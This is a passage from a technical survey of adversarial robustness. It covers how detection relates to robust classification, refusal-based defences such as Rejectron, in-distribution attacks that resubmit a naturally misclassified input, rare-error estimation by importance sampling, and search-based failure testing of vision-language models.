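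Some of these claims would still be remarkable. In 2018, Lee and colleagues claimed at least 81% accuracy for their detector on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255. The most robust published classifier is less accurate than that even at the smaller budget of 8/255.

Such figures usually arise because researchers tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks. Designing an attack for the detector doesn't guarantee a good test either. A 2021 paper by Raghuram and colleagues used such an attack on handwritten digits and still claimed at least 74% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often submit a genuine digit of another class. A detector that looks for unnatural pictures has no basis for rejecting it, but the usual definition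 counts accepting it as a failure.

Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector by other researchers has 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

### The limits of the equivalence

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is impractical as a defence because its second step searches a ball of images around the input for one that a neural network accepts, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. A fast detector could therefore exist without a matching fast classifier.

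Tramèr doubts that this gap makes the published detectors' claims plausible. The construction needs no more training examples than the detector did, and a lack of examples seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for their Gaussian classes, where no amount of computation makes up for missing data. So, as far as anyone knows, a detector that needs only the usual training set is as surprising as the classifier it implies. But this judgement is about present techniques, and Tramèr leaves open whether slow computation could achieve robustness that fast computation can't.

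Limits that hold for every classifier, regardless of computing time, also apply to detectors. If no classifier can reach a certain robust accuracy at a budget of $\epsilon$ with a given amount of data, no detector can reach it at $2\epsilon$. (The paper gives $\epsilon/2$ for the detector, but the construction supports $2\epsilon$.) The trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task therefore applies to detectors. Results that depend on computing time don't carry over.

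This links detection to robust classification but doesn't prove that detection is impossible. Anyone who solved robust classification at 4/255 would, at least in principle, have a detector for 8/255. The link requires a proper distance between pictures. The size of an adversarial patch, a block of pixels that the attacker may change completely, isn't one, because two small patches in different places can't be combined into one patch of their total size.

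A detector that meets Tramèr's definition on a picture also protects it against in-distribution errors, since the definition covers everything in the ball around the picture. If a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of pictures, a detector that refused exactly those pictures would leave the classifier's ordinary accuracy unchanged, but it is difficult to identify them. A test like PixelDefend's, which checks only whether a picture is likely, doesn't guarantee detection, because an adversarial picture from the data source can be as likely as the pictures around it.

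### Looking at many inputs at once

A change too small to detect in one picture may show up in the average over many. Suppose attacks shift some measured statistic by 0.3 standard deviations per picture. That is little help in judging a single picture, but the average of 100 attacked pictures is three standard errors from its usual value, which would rarely happen by chance. If only one picture in ten is attacked, the average shifts by a tenth as much, and the detector needs 10,000 pictures for the same confidence.

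An attacker can respond by keeping the averages and correlations of the whole batch close to those of natural data, instead of keeping each picture's suspicion score low. The attacks on tables of records are meant to do the same. The detector can then measure other statistics, and the attacker can add those to the search. A batch that passes matches natural data on the measured statistics, but the classifier may still mislabel the pictures in it.

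If the adversarial inputs are all genuine data, the test can detect only how the attacker selected them, and an attacker who mixes a few of them into many ordinary pictures avoids detection.

### Refusing to answer with a guarantee

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way of using the batch that doesn't depend on choosing the right statistics. They place no limit on what the attacker may submit, so the inputs need not be close to anything in the data. Let $P$ be the distribution of natural inputs and $Q$ the distribution of the inputs to classify. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$, and may refuse to answer. With high probability, it achieves

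$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{refuses } x] + \Pr_{x \sim Q}[\text{answers } x \text{ wrongly}] \le \epsilon.$$

The algorithm, called Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier $h$. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects all the inputs on which the two differ, because the training data isn't enough to determine which is right. It repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

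A defence must see the test inputs, because an attacker can defeat any fixed classifier that makes mistakes by finding one misclassified input and submitting it over and over. A fixed detector will also fail if it accepts that input. Goldwasser and colleagues ran a version of this attack with handwritten letters, repeating those that a trained classifier got wrong. A simplified form of their method kept its accuracy high, and most of the letters it refused to classify were adversarial.

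A learner can detect a large group of test inputs that falls where there are no training examples. Suppose the correct label is "positive" inside some unknown interval of numbers and "negative" outside it, and all the training examples are negative. The learner refuses to classify test numbers in any interval that contains more than $k$ of them and no training examples, and it answers "negative" everywhere else. The positive interval contains no training examples, so if more than $k$ test numbers fall in it, the learner refuses to classify them. It therefore makes at most $k$ mistakes.

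A version of the guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who picks the test inputs one by one after seeing $h$. But it assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class of rules that isn't too flexible. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, $\epsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1% for $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$.

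Large neural networks are too flexible for Rejectron. If they can fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, some network will agree with $h$ on every training example and disagree with it on every test input. Rejectron would then refuse every test input, including natural pictures. It also needs to find the best rule in the class, which is intractable for neural networks in general.

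Where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers in-distribution inputs. If an attacker fills the batch with copies of one genuine photograph that $h$ gets wrong, the learner refuses nearly all of them, because refusing that photograph barely raises the rejection rate on inputs drawn from $P$. But the guarantee only limits the share of wrong answers in the batch. One misclassified adversarial photograph among 10,000 natural ones adds about 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, well within an $\epsilon$ of 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will refuse or correctly classify any individual in-distribution adversarial example.

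### When correcting is easier than detecting

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender who can't recognise hostile inputs could still answer them correctly. In their setup, the defender trains a model $f$ and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs $\mathbf{x}$. In defence by detection, the defender either flags the batch or returns the answers of $f$. In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace those answers with new ones, $\mathbf{y}$.

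Both kinds of defence must rarely flag a natural batch. They must also keep the chance of an unflagged batch with too many wrong answers below a small $\delta$:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x}, f(\mathbf{x})) > \epsilon \text{ and no flag}] \le \delta \quad \text{for detection},$$

with $\mathbf{y}$ in place of $f(\mathbf{x})$ for mitigation. This must hold against every attacker with limited computing time, and there is no limit on how far the inputs may be from natural ones.

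For classification, a detector can be turned into a mitigator by returning the answers of $f$ together with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, we compare its new answers with those of $f$ and flag the batch if they differ on more than a fraction $4\epsilon$ of the inputs, or if the mitigator itself flags it. On a natural batch, both sets of answers are almost always wrong on at most $2\epsilon$ of the inputs, so they differ on at most $4\epsilon$ and do not trigger a false alarm. If $f$ is wrong on more than $7\epsilon$ of a hostile batch and the two sets of answers differ on at most $4\epsilon$, the new answers must be wrong on more than $3\epsilon$. A working mitigator almost never returns that many wrong answers without flagging the batch.

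Unlike Tramèr's, this conversion is fast and doesn't halve any distance. The two results are compatible because Gluch and Goldwasser allow the mitigator to refuse a batch, while Tramèr's classifier has to answer every time.

The proof also suggests that catching an in-distribution error requires better answers to compare with the model's. The detector in the proof makes this comparison rather than checking whether an input looks natural, so it can catch a wrong answer on an ordinary picture. The equivalence doesn't supply those better answers, and nobody has a mitigator for photographs that meets the definition.

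The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, in which one input has many acceptable outputs. Two good models will usually give different outputs for the same input, so a difference between them does not indicate an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools are secure.

Inputs in their task come in levels of difficulty, and a correct output for an input at level $k$ is itself a valid input at least $\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ levels higher. An attacker can start with an easy input and feed the model its own outputs until one is too hard for it. The data source also produces inputs at that level, but they are extremely rare because each level is half as common as the one below. Half of all natural inputs are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts the hard input. No efficient test can then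 distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input, so a test that flagged it would flag ordinary inputs as well.

The defender can still answer the hostile input correctly. If training took $K$ examples, about $\sqrt{K}$ fresh ones are enough to build a slightly stronger model that handles the hardest input the attacker can reach. This works only if the attacker has far fewer than $K$ examples. The hostile input also doesn't have to resemble any input that the model gets right, so it is in-distribution without being an adversarial example in the usual sense. For a photograph classifier, where each picture has one correct label, detection and correction are equivalent, so a defender who could reliably correct such errors could also detect them.

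## How the in-distribution threat model changes attacks, tests and guarantees

An attacker who may submit ordinary photographs only needs to find one that the classifier gets wrong and submit it repeatedly, unaltered. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) uses this attack to separate two assumptions behind most machine learning: that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that each example is independent of the others.

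The usual pixel attack breaks the assumption of identical distributions. It starts from a new photograph each time, so its inputs are still independent, but it turns each photograph into something the data source would hardly ever produce. An attacker who repeats a natural mistake breaks independence instead, and every input is a genuine product of the data source. (Strictly, this also changes the distribution, because the attacker selects an input that the model gets wrong, but nothing about the photograph itself gives that away.)

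### One mistake, repeated

Suppose a classifier mislabels one photograph in a million. In 10,000 random uses, the chance of any error is about 1%. An attacker who tries random photographs needs a million attempts on average to find one that the classifier mislabels, but can then submit that photograph repeatedly, and the classifier will mislabel it every time. If the attacker has a copy of the model that labels 100 photographs a second, the search takes about three hours, and the operators of the real system never see the failed attempts.

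For a model with error rate $r$ and an attacker with $m$ submissions, Goodfellow estimates the error rate under attack as

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m},$$

because the first mistake takes $1/r$ attempts on average. A CIFAR-10 model with a 2% error rate would get about 99.5% of 10,000 submissions wrong. By this formula, an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 would keep the figure down to 5%. But the formula uses the average waiting time, and a lucky attacker finds a mistake much sooner. Averaged over all the possible waiting times, a model with that error rate would get about 37% of the submissions wrong. Keeping the figure to 5% takes an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

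Adversarial training and certificates don't stop this attack, because they produce a fixed model that still makes some natural errors. Adding randomness to the answers helps only a little, because the model still gets an input wrong at least half the time if the true label isn't its most probable answer. Letting the model refuse some inputs works only if it refuses every input it would get wrong.

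Goodfellow concludes that a secure model has to keep changing after its release. His simplest example is a model that stores every input and rejects repeats, so the attacker needs a new mistake each time. He offers this as an illustration, not a practical defence. Slight noise would make a repeated picture look new, and honest users sometimes submit the same input, such as an email sent to several people. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect many different mistakes in advance, although finding 10,000 in a model that errs once in a million would mean checking about ten billion photographs.

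The danger also depends on how freely an attacker can experiment. Someone trying to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with every failed attempt, but an attacker trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts. One success is enough, because that image can then spread as apparently verified.

An attacker needs an error close to a correctly classified input only when a particular picture has to fool the model. If a slight change of viewpoint turns that picture into an in-distribution error, the attacker can use the new view and keep the same subject.

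### Whether real attackers stay within the distribution

Madan and colleagues consider in-distribution errors especially worrying because they can occur without engineered noise. They can also happen by accident, and a detector for unnatural images would miss them. But when inputs are drawn at random, accidental errors occur at the rate given by the test error, however close they lie to other inputs. They can do more harm when conditions repeat. For example, a camera fixed above a conveyor belt might show every part from the same angle that the network misclassifies.

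The main case against this threat model is that real attackers have more freedom. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by what they can submit:

- an altered input that people can't distinguish from the original;
- any altered version that keeps the original content;
- any input that doesn't look suspicious;
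- any input with the required content, such as an advertisement;
- any input at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes. Somebody illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. None of these attackers has any reason to stay within the training distribution.

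Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.3. When they altered the background freely but left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also often caused a misclassification, with a median of six attempts needed.

But the paper also gives a reason to study natural errors. In its "test set attack", the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Any defence with some test error is vulnerable to this attack, and a defence that raises test error makes it easier. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with the emphasis on the total volume of errors. He argues that security also depends on how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to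 how often they expect attacks. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Robustness to an in-distribution attacker is a useful minimum standard. An attacker who can submit arbitrary inputs can also submit natural ones, so a model that fails against natural inputs also fails against this stronger attacker. Meeting this standard doesn't show that the model can cope with deliberately unnatural inputs.

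In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ge, Chau and colleagues argue that defences are unlikely to remove all adversarial examples, because an attacker can use any input on which the model and people disagree. This is a good argument about errors in general, but their formal definition also requires an adversarial example to be close to a correctly classified input. A model could therefore make a few errors far from any such input and have no adversarial examples.

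They also describe a more capable attacker, who doesn't know the model's parameters but knows how its developers trained it. This attacker trains several substitute models, looks for an input that fools many of them, and checks it on further substitutes before using it on the real target. The same procedure could screen natural photographs for errors that the models share.

### Tests and guarantees for a known distribution

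*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes the share of inputs that an allowed change could turn into failures from a given attack's ability to find such a change. That share measures in-distribution vulnerability only if every allowed change keeps the input on the data manifold.

In a rendered world, researchers know the probability of every camera and lighting setting, so they can also estimate how often errors occur. Random testing is slow for rare errors. Showing with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in a million inputs takes about three million random tests without a failure. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, draws more inputs from the regions where a search has found errors and corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the true density of the settings and $q$ the density used for sampling, then

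$$\mu(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_E(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E(x)$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model fails whenever one normally distributed setting is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a million draws. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary draws. If the draws are centred on 4.75 instead, half of them fail, and about 540 are enough. But if the model also fails below $-4.75$, these draws will almost never reach that region, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. Centring draws on failures that a search has found therefore measures the errors near those failures and can miss the rest.

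A certificate can cover changes to the settings instead of changes to the pixels. The margin calculation is the same as for pixels, except that the constant $K$ limits how fast the classifier's scores change as the generator's latent vector changes. Such a certificate can cover the slight camera movement that moved the picture of the striped awning far outside its pixel ball. It applies only to pictures the generator can make, and $K$ has to hold for the generator and classifier together.

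Certificates could cover an entire artificial distribution if it had few enough settings. Suppose only three camera settings vary for a given object, and each certificate covers changes of up to 5% of each setting's range in either direction. A grid of 1,000 certificates would then cover every possible picture of that object, and if the certified answers were all correct, the error set would be empty. The grid would need ten billion certificates for ten settings, and $10^{21}$ for the 21 settings in Madan and colleagues' scenes with one light.

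Researchers should also report robustness on and off the manifold separately, because a single figure would hide how poorly networks trained on pixel attacks do against latent ones. For latent attacks, they need to state how often the search changed the true label.

### Searched errors and collected errors

Researchers can also collect unaltered photographs that a model gets wrong, as in the dataset known as "natural adversarial examples". Gilmer and colleagues give a less formal example. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, posted pictures that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

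Collections of misclassified photographs avoid the problem of unrealistic generated images. But a real photograph may still come from a different source than the training data, as the dachshund probably does. A collection also doesn't show how close each error is to a correctly classified picture, and it can't show how often such errors occur because it includes only misclassified pictures. A search starts from a correctly classified picture and can measure how far it had to move to find an error, but how realistic the result is depends on the program that generates the pictures.

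### Searches on vision-language models

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for object poses that make vision-language models fail. These models take a picture and some text and can answer questions about the picture. The program cuts the object out of a single photograph, builds a 3D version, and puts it back into the scene after turning, moving or resizing it. The search uses CMA-ES, the technique behind CMA-Search, to adjust the six numbers that describe the new pose. A separate network scores how natural each picture looks, which steers the search away from distorted images.

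| Model and task | Unaltered photographs | Random poses | Searched pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming the object | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, answering questions | 68.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

The search made a large difference for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but random poses alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o lost. Ruan and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's internals, so they designed the pictures to fool a CLIP model. A search run directly on GPT-4o might have lowered its score further.

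Some of the loss may come from the image-making programs. Even with the naturalness network, the pictures scored only about 2.5 on a five-point scale for both realism and physical plausibility. Ruan and colleagues therefore recreated the poses with 12 real objects and filmed them. OpenCLIP recognised all the objects in their natural positions and none in the generated pictures, but it was right on 51.3% of the 3,807 video frames. So pose does cause failures, though the generated pictures exaggerated its effect. Ruan and colleagues describe these poses as a distribution shift, and the pose changes can be large, so the results don't establish that the errors are in-distribution or imperceptible.

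In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) controlled for image reconstruction more directly. They encoded each picture as a 32 by 32 grid of visual codes, chosen from 8,192, then replaced the most frequent codes with others and reworded the accompanying text. Before testing a model on these changes, they passed the original picture through the same encoder and decoder and kept it only if the model still answered correctly, so reconstruction errors alone couldn't explain the later failures.

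Before seeing the tested model's response, a separate judge model decided whether each altered input still had the same correct answer. In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, so a study that counted every changed response as an error would have wrongly included them. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge in 88.8% to 94.6% of cases, depending on the kind of failure.

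Duan and colleagues also looked for cases where a model answered correctly when either the picture or the text was changed alone, but failed when both were changed. In a further test on general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found between 112 and 250 such failures per 1,000 combined tests. These models are no longer the strongest available. Also, pictures with replaced codes may look realistic even if the training source could not have produced them.

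Other searches vary only the question. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a model trained by trial and error to write questions that another model answers incorrectly. The question-writing model found 126 failures, and the best alternative method found 109.

*AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites results in which moving the camera cut the success rate of robot-control models from over 90% to below 30%. These models were trained on a limited set of viewpoints, so the failures are evidence of poor generalisation to new views, unlike the errors that Madan and colleagues found within the training range. An extra camera on the robot's wrist can hide this problem, because its view barely changes when the main camera moves. In one comparison in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), a model with a wrist camera lost 19 percentage points when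 the main camera moved, while a version without one lost 67.
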